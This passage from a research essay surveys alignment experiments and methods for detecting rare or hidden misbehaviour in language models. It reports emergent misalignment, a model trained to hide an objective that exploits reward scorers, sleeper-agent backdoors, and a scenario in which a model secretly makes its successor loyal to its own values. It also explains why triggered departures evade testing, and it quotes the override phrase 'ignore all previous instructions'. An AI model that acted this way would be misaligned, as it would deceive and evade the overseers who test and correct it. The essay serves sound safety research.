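If a language model plays an assistant by predicting what an AI assistant would do, text about AI could change how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems took misaligned actions in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's.

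The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the rest out of the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

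| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-back scenarios. The documents about misaligned AIs added only six points, and they added nothing on the held-back scenarios. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% may partly reflect indecision rather than an expectation that AIs misbehave.

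All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also chose it less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Synthetic documents changed the models' choices more when they were added near the end of pretraining, and in some of these versions the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

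The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. It is weaker evidence about dangerous conduct, because the models only picked between two written options and pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds. Accurate prediction also explains the result without an inner agent, since a model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AIs should predict that the next AI will behave well.

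### A harmful character from narrow training

Post-training can bring out a harmful character that its examples never describe. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and did not appear when the code was secure or when the request presented the flaws as educational.

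Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used about 6,000 examples for each subject. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

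Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning as another way of giving a predictor evidence about what it is predicting. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the assistant it is predicting is malicious, and each flawed answer is twice as likely from a malicious assistant as from a good one. After ten such answers, the odds rise 1,024-fold, and the probability is just over 50%. If a user asks for flawed code for a lesson, a good assistant would provide it too, so the answer is hardly evidence of malice.

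This account predicts the controls well but overstates the effect. It predicts that after thousands of examples the model would be certain the assistant was malicious, whereas real models give malicious answers only some of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which used different questions and scoring, reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, with the most misalignment on questions about safety and harm. The models may link the character partly to the subject of the training examples, and gradient descent only roughly approximates Bayesian updating.

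Researchers have also found evidence of the character inside the networks. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In Vetter and colleagues' largest model, strengthening one such feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning did.

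Reinforcement learning can bring out the character too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned and sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because a reward contains so little information, they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify. Selecting a character to which the model already assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten bits, far fewer than building one from nothing would take.

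Even if the character comes from pretraining text, further training on that text may not be enough to bring it out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Training on stories about villains seems to matter less than training on examples in which the assistant answers like one. This may also be why the documents about misaligned AIs had so little effect in the pretraining experiment.

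A shift towards a harmful character may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes, based partly on questionnaires that models answered while playing different people, that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. This damage would make the model worse at predicting people, which training on general text could correct. A switch to a harmful character without this damage need not make its predictions worse.

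The misalignment is at least easy to reverse in the laboratory. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on 200 harmless examples completely removed it from a model that had been trained on insecure code. But developers have to notice the misalignment first. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, pretraining on documents about aligned AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

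### Marking what people wrote

Ordinary pretraining treats a liar's sentence and a measurement alike, as text to predict. Bengio and colleagues propose to separate the two before training their Scientist AI, by turning every source into records of two kinds. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards would be recorded as something "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025".

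Training connects the two kinds of record by requiring the predictor to treat "X is true" as one possible explanation of why someone wrote X. The predictor rates statements instead of continuing texts, so it can learn from a speech by a dictator or a malign AI without learning to continue the speech. It also has no assistant character for narrow fine-tuning to replace.

In the alignment paper example, a language model that assigns a 9% probability to the author being malign has roughly a 9% chance of writing as that author. The Scientist AI could instead report the 9% when asked who wrote the paper, and separately estimate whether the proposed solution works. For the same reason, an instruction hidden in a document would have much less influence on the Scientist AI. LawZero, which is developing the design, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the system would treat "ignore all previous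 instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. LawZero calls for more study of this protection.

Marking sources wouldn't stop people from asking for dangerous forecasts. Someone could ask how likely a malign AI would be to write each of many sentences, and piece together its plan from the honest answers. The guardrail might withhold those answers, but the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Honest answers can also be wrong if a malign AI has fabricated much of the evidence. Marking sources also doesn't rule out an inner agent with its own goal. The safety argument relies on the rarity of coordinated errors to address that risk.

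The proposal also lacks an algorithm for the marking, since Bengio and colleagues specify only what the marking must achieve. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the predictor would see few confirmed facts about politics or people's motives. Bengio and colleagues assume that what the predictor learns about truth elsewhere will carry over to these subjects, but say this needs to be tested empirically.

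Developers of ordinary language models could use a simpler form of marking, labeling training documents with their true date and web address so that users could prompt for text from a reliable site. Hubinger and colleagues suggest such labels for other reasons. The labels would help the model distinguish research from parody, but it would still be continuing text, and a deceptive AI could publish on a reliable site too. Bengio and colleagues mention an intermediate experiment in which researchers would fine-tune a pretrained language model on marked data with the Scientist AI objective and test whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

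## How the claim can be tested

The simplest test is to sample a model's outputs and count the failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Establishing a bound of one in a billion requires three billion trials without a failure. A service with a billion conversations a day might need a bound of one in 36 trillion, which requires more than a hundred trillion such trials.

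The bound holds only for the distribution the tester samples. Suppose a model fails whenever it sees a trigger that appears in one test conversation in a trillion and in one real conversation in ten. Three billion tests have about a 0.3% chance of including the trigger, so the tester will almost certainly report a failure rate below one in a billion for a model that fails in a tenth of its real conversations. Kosoy's synthetic environments avoid this problem only if real use effectively follows the same distribution as the tests.

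Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations that began with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted the rate of misbehaviour better than deliberately difficult prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. On average, it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Like any sampling method, it also can't measure events too rare to appear in the sample.

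### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear. In a 2022 experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier that read short pieces of fiction and had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote passages that included injuries but that the classifier accepted, and the researchers trained it on those passages and on paraphrases of them. They also gave the contractors a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score. This adversarial training increased the time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

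The classifier still failed, and the researchers, using different tricks from the contractors, found more blatant failures. On ordinary test passages, classifiers trained with and without adversarial examples missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones. For *n* injurious passages, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 6.3/*n* after two misses (0.26% here) and 7.8/*n* after three (0.32%), so this test can't show which classifier is safer.

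For adversarial training to work, attackers must be able to find the dangerous inputs, and somebody must be able to recognise a failure. Doubling the search time helps against failures that people can find in half an hour, but gives little assurance about a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

Another kind of search keeps the question fixed and samples many answers to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

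To avoid collecting so many answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal states to make an unsafe version and sampled answers from it. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, the answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. A thousand samples from the unsafe version then contain about 100 harmful answers. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. A forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, reports a further improvement on similar prompts.

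The unsafe version has to produce the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. That is plausible for a model that sometimes fails to refuse, but much less plausible for an inner agent, because a tester who doesn't know the agent's goal doesn't know how to alter the model to bring out its departures. If the question doesn't contain the trigger, there may be no departures to bring out. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question is weak evidence about a similar one.

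### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability *p* that the model produces a certain bad output for each query in a test set. This probability can be far too small to show up in a few samples. They extrapolate from the ten largest values to a larger number of queries using a power law, in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest query by about the same factor.

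Suppose *p* is the probability of a bad output, and −ln *p* is 16 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 12 for the riskiest of 1,000. If each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, 0.75, the forecast is 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000. The probability of a bad output on the riskiest query then rises from about one in nine million for 100 queries to one in 850 for 100,000.

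Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

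In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the worst responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In tests on 12 models, they estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

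These two methods work if a model approaches failure gradually, but an agent that predicts faithfully until its trigger appears may give no warning. If the trigger occurs in one query in a million and raises *p* from 10^−20 to 0.9, the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries will almost certainly reveal only ordinary errors. A less precise agent might be detectable because it reacts slightly to inputs that resemble its trigger, as the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues did before further training on clean text.

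### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such an estimate could expose a deceptive model even if the model nearly always recognises a test. The model will have a small chance of mistaking a test for a real opportunity. That chance may be far too small for testers to see the mistake, but it should be much larger than a harmless model's chance of taking a complicated catastrophic action by accident.

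In the center's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is active one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is 10^−40. An inner agent would violate that independence. If a single switch turns on all 20 features and is on one time in a billion, the probability is 10^−9, so a good estimator has to find the switch. The method also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and the center doesn't yet know how to build one with the required properties.

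Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a much simpler version on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose a distribution of inputs and a particular token, and asked how often the token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 10^−9 to 10^−5, by running about four billion samples. They then compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal states on ordinary inputs. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

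One of the extrapolation methods splits each internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different samples, so it can form about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 samples. But if no sample activates the trigger's detector, no combination will either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator for the same range of probabilities. It searches the space of internal states for those that would produce the token.

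The Alignment Research Center's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, without running the network on any input. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs. With the computation that sampling needs for *N* trials, its error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities as small as 1/(100*N*). If that worked on a language model, the computation for ten million trials might be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event.

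These networks were untrained, though, with random weights. The center expects trained networks to be much harder, because the algorithm would need extra information about which patterns in the weights matter, updated as training goes on. This method is the only one here that could in principle find a departure on an input that never appears in any test, but it doesn't yet work on any trained network.

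### Probes and blind audits

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried a simpler way to examine the internals of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded a model's internal states as it read a "yes" and a "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two as a probe. The probe predicted when the models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers had used no examples of the trigger to build it.

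The probe works only if a planned departure shows up as a simple direction in the model's internal states. The researchers acknowledged that the planting itself may have produced that direction. An agent that arose by itself might not have one. The probe also responds only when the trigger is present, so it can raise an alarm during use but can't rule out a planned departure in advance. False alarms are a serious problem because real departures would be so rare. If a probe wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, a billion conversations produce a million false alarms, against perhaps one real departure.

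Blind audits test whether investigators can discover a hidden objective without being told what it is. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during post-training, and to conceal this. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the objective affected many ordinary answers and the training data contained evidence of it. An agent that acts only on a rare trigger would leave investigators much less evidence.

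Efficient tests of a model's outputs cannot find every planted behaviour. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no such test will detect.

### Planting a goal and leaving it unused

Researchers can more easily test whether training erodes an idle agent than whether a given model contains one, because they can plant something agent-like in a model and watch what happens to it during training.

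Researchers could train a predictor with 100 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with short trading stories. In each story, a character says what she wants, reads three offers and accepts one. To predict her choice, the network has to compare the offers with her goal. The researchers would then add stories that contain a trigger, such as the name of an invented town, and in which every character accepts the offer with the most copper, whatever she said she wanted. If the network also predicts this choice when the trigger appears with offers that were in none of the added stories, it has learned a simple goal that depends on the trigger, and not just a fixed reply.

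The researchers would then remove the planted stories and continue pretraining on 20 billion tokens of clean text. At 500,000 tokens per update, that is 40,000 updates. They would vary four things:

- **Trigger frequency.** The town's name could be absent from the clean text, or appear once per billion, per hundred million or per ten million tokens, always in stories where the characters choose what they want. That gives 0, 20, 200 or 2,000 corrections.
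- **Weight decay.** The settings could be 0, 0.1 and 1.0, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001.
- **Training length.** Saving the network after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 updates would show the course of any decline.
- **Parameter sharing.** In one version, planting changes all the parameters and the clean text still includes trading stories, so prediction keeps using the comparison machinery. A second version removes those stories. A third confines the planted behaviour to units reserved for it.

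With three random seeds for each combination, this takes 108 runs. Each run requires about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which would take roughly eight hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The whole experiment would therefore take about 900 processor-hours.

To measure how much of the planted behaviour survives, the researchers could subtract the log-odds that a clean twin gives the copper offer from those the network gives it, then divide the difference by its value right after planting. They should also count how many planted stories it takes to restore the behaviour in the network, and how many it takes to teach it to the clean twin. Comparing the two counts would show whether training had removed the behaviour or only suppressed it.

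### What the two views predict

If weight decay is the main cause of erosion, the curve has a known shape. When a behaviour's effect on the output passes through *k* weights in a row, and nothing else changes them, its strength after *t* updates is

exp(−*k* × learning rate × weight decay × *t*).

After 40,000 updates with three weights, 30% of the strength remains at a weight decay of 0.1, about six millionths at 1.0, and all of it at zero. Curves for different settings should therefore coincide when plotted against learning rate × weight decay × updates.

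If training on other text is the main cause, the strength should fall with the logarithm of the number of updates, even without weight decay. If the strength faded as fast as the invented facts in Chang and colleagues' study, it would lose about 65% of its original value between update 100 and update 40,000.

| Condition | Erosion view | Persistence view |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no weight decay | falls with the logarithm of training length | a small early dip, then flat |
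| No trigger, decay of 0.1 | keeps falling towards zero | levels off well above zero |
| No trigger, decay of 1.0 | disappears early | falls, but survives where prediction uses the same weights |
| Trigger in clean text | disappears even sooner | falls with the number of corrections |
| Prediction still uses the shared machinery | falls as those parameters specialise in prediction | survives longest |
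| Reserved units | falls at the rate set by weight decay | nearly flat if decay is weak |

The runs in which the trigger never appears matter most, because under both views repeated corrections should weaken the behaviour when the trigger does appear. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) proposes a rule of thumb that a circuit survives only if it still receives a gradient and the curvature of the loss around it exceeds the pull of weight decay. A circuit that has no effect on the loss fails both conditions, so the rule suggests that the behaviour would erode in these runs.

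A curve that levels off would not be conclusive evidence for persistence, though. A theorem by Varma and colleagues covers circuits that give the same outputs in training, as an idle agent and a constant would. Weight decay favours the most efficient circuit, the one that needs the smallest parameters, but how strongly depends on how fast a circuit's output grows with its parameters. If the output grows faster than the square of the parameters, the most efficient circuit ends up with all the weight, whereas if it grows more slowly, every circuit keeps some. A planted goal could therefore weaken for a long time and then stop weakening without disappearing, even though erosion is at work.

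### Controls and earlier experiments

A decline in the planted goal could have several causes, so the experiment needs comparisons that separate them.

- A clean twin with the same seed and text order shows how often an ordinary network would pick the copper anyway.
- A fixed reply planted on another trigger, at the same initial strength, shows whether a goal is more fragile than a reflex.
- The researchers should also search the clean text for near matches to the trigger and record how strongly the detector responds to it. Otherwise a correction might pass for erosion.
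- The form of weight decay needs its own comparison. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, balancing the older method's decay for each unit left only 1.3% of the units nearly unused, about as few as with AdamW, and also lowered the loss on new text.

How a behaviour is planted may matter as much as anything else. Souly and colleagues planted behaviours using several mixtures of clean and planted text. Every mixture worked almost perfectly at first, but the behaviours faded at different rates during further clean pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that one design for their planted documents produced a much weaker behaviour than another.

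Researchers could avoid rewarding the behaviour directly by writing the circuit into the network themselves. *Tracr* (2023) turns small programs into transformer weights and suggests using the result to study how learning changes known circuits. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to contain such a program, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without training. A handwritten circuit may be more isolated than one built by gradient descent, so it would be best to run both versions.

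Souly and colleagues appear to have run the closest existing experiment, in which they measured how a planted behaviour fades during clean pretraining. The behaviour was switching languages, not pursuing a goal, and they published comparisons of different ways to mix in the planted text, but not of weight decay or parameter sharing. The ungrokking experiments varied weight decay, but in small networks that learned arithmetic.

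*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) suggests a way to extend the test to larger models. It saved compute by combining many pretraining experiments, including two planted behaviours from earlier work, in a single run. Huang and colleagues found that planted behaviours can overwrite one another, so a few would also need separate runs as a check.

### Loss on rare slices

A second test looks for departures in a network that nobody has tampered with. Average loss is too noisy to reveal them. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and are independent, the average over a billion tokens held out of training has a standard error of about 0.00008 nats. The earlier departure of 6.2 nats on one token in a billion changes the average by only about 1/13,000 of that error. Comparing two networks on the same text would reduce the noise, but the average losses of two harmless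 networks can easily differ by more than the departure adds.

The same departure is obvious in a slice of the data that contains only triggered contexts. With 1,000 of them, the departure adds 6.2 nats to the loss, and the standard error is about 0.08 nats. The researchers don't know the trigger, so they would have to divide the held-out text in many ways, such as by date, language, format, website and subject, and by which internal features are active. If they tested a million slices of 1,000 contexts each, about 50,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. With a threshold strict enough to allow only a 5% chance of any false alarm, they could still detect an extra loss of about 0.42 nats.

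A network predicts badly where it has little training data, so a high loss on a rare slice of inputs isn't enough to raise suspicion. Researchers also need an estimate of an ordinary network's loss on that slice, for instance from several networks trained separately on the same text. If the training process tends to produce a departure, those networks might all share it, so the direction of the errors matters too. Gaps in knowledge should produce scattered errors, whereas an agent's errors should favour some outcome across contexts that otherwise have little in common.

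This test could also count against the argument about rare departures. If training corrects departures in proportion to how often they occur, unexplained losses should be large only on rare slices of the data. A large, consistent error on a common slice would be hard to reconcile with that argument if the network has the capacity to predict the slice correctly.

To test a network on inputs that never occur in training, researchers could remove every document with a certain feature, such as a particular file format, from the training data and measure the network's loss on those documents after training. They can also measure its loss on text written after the training cutoff, which contains dates and events the network could not have seen, and they can do this without letting the network act on anything. They should plant a known trigger in some of the networks and keep it secret from the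 analysts, because if the analysts miss a planted departure, their failure to find one in another network doesn't show that it has none.
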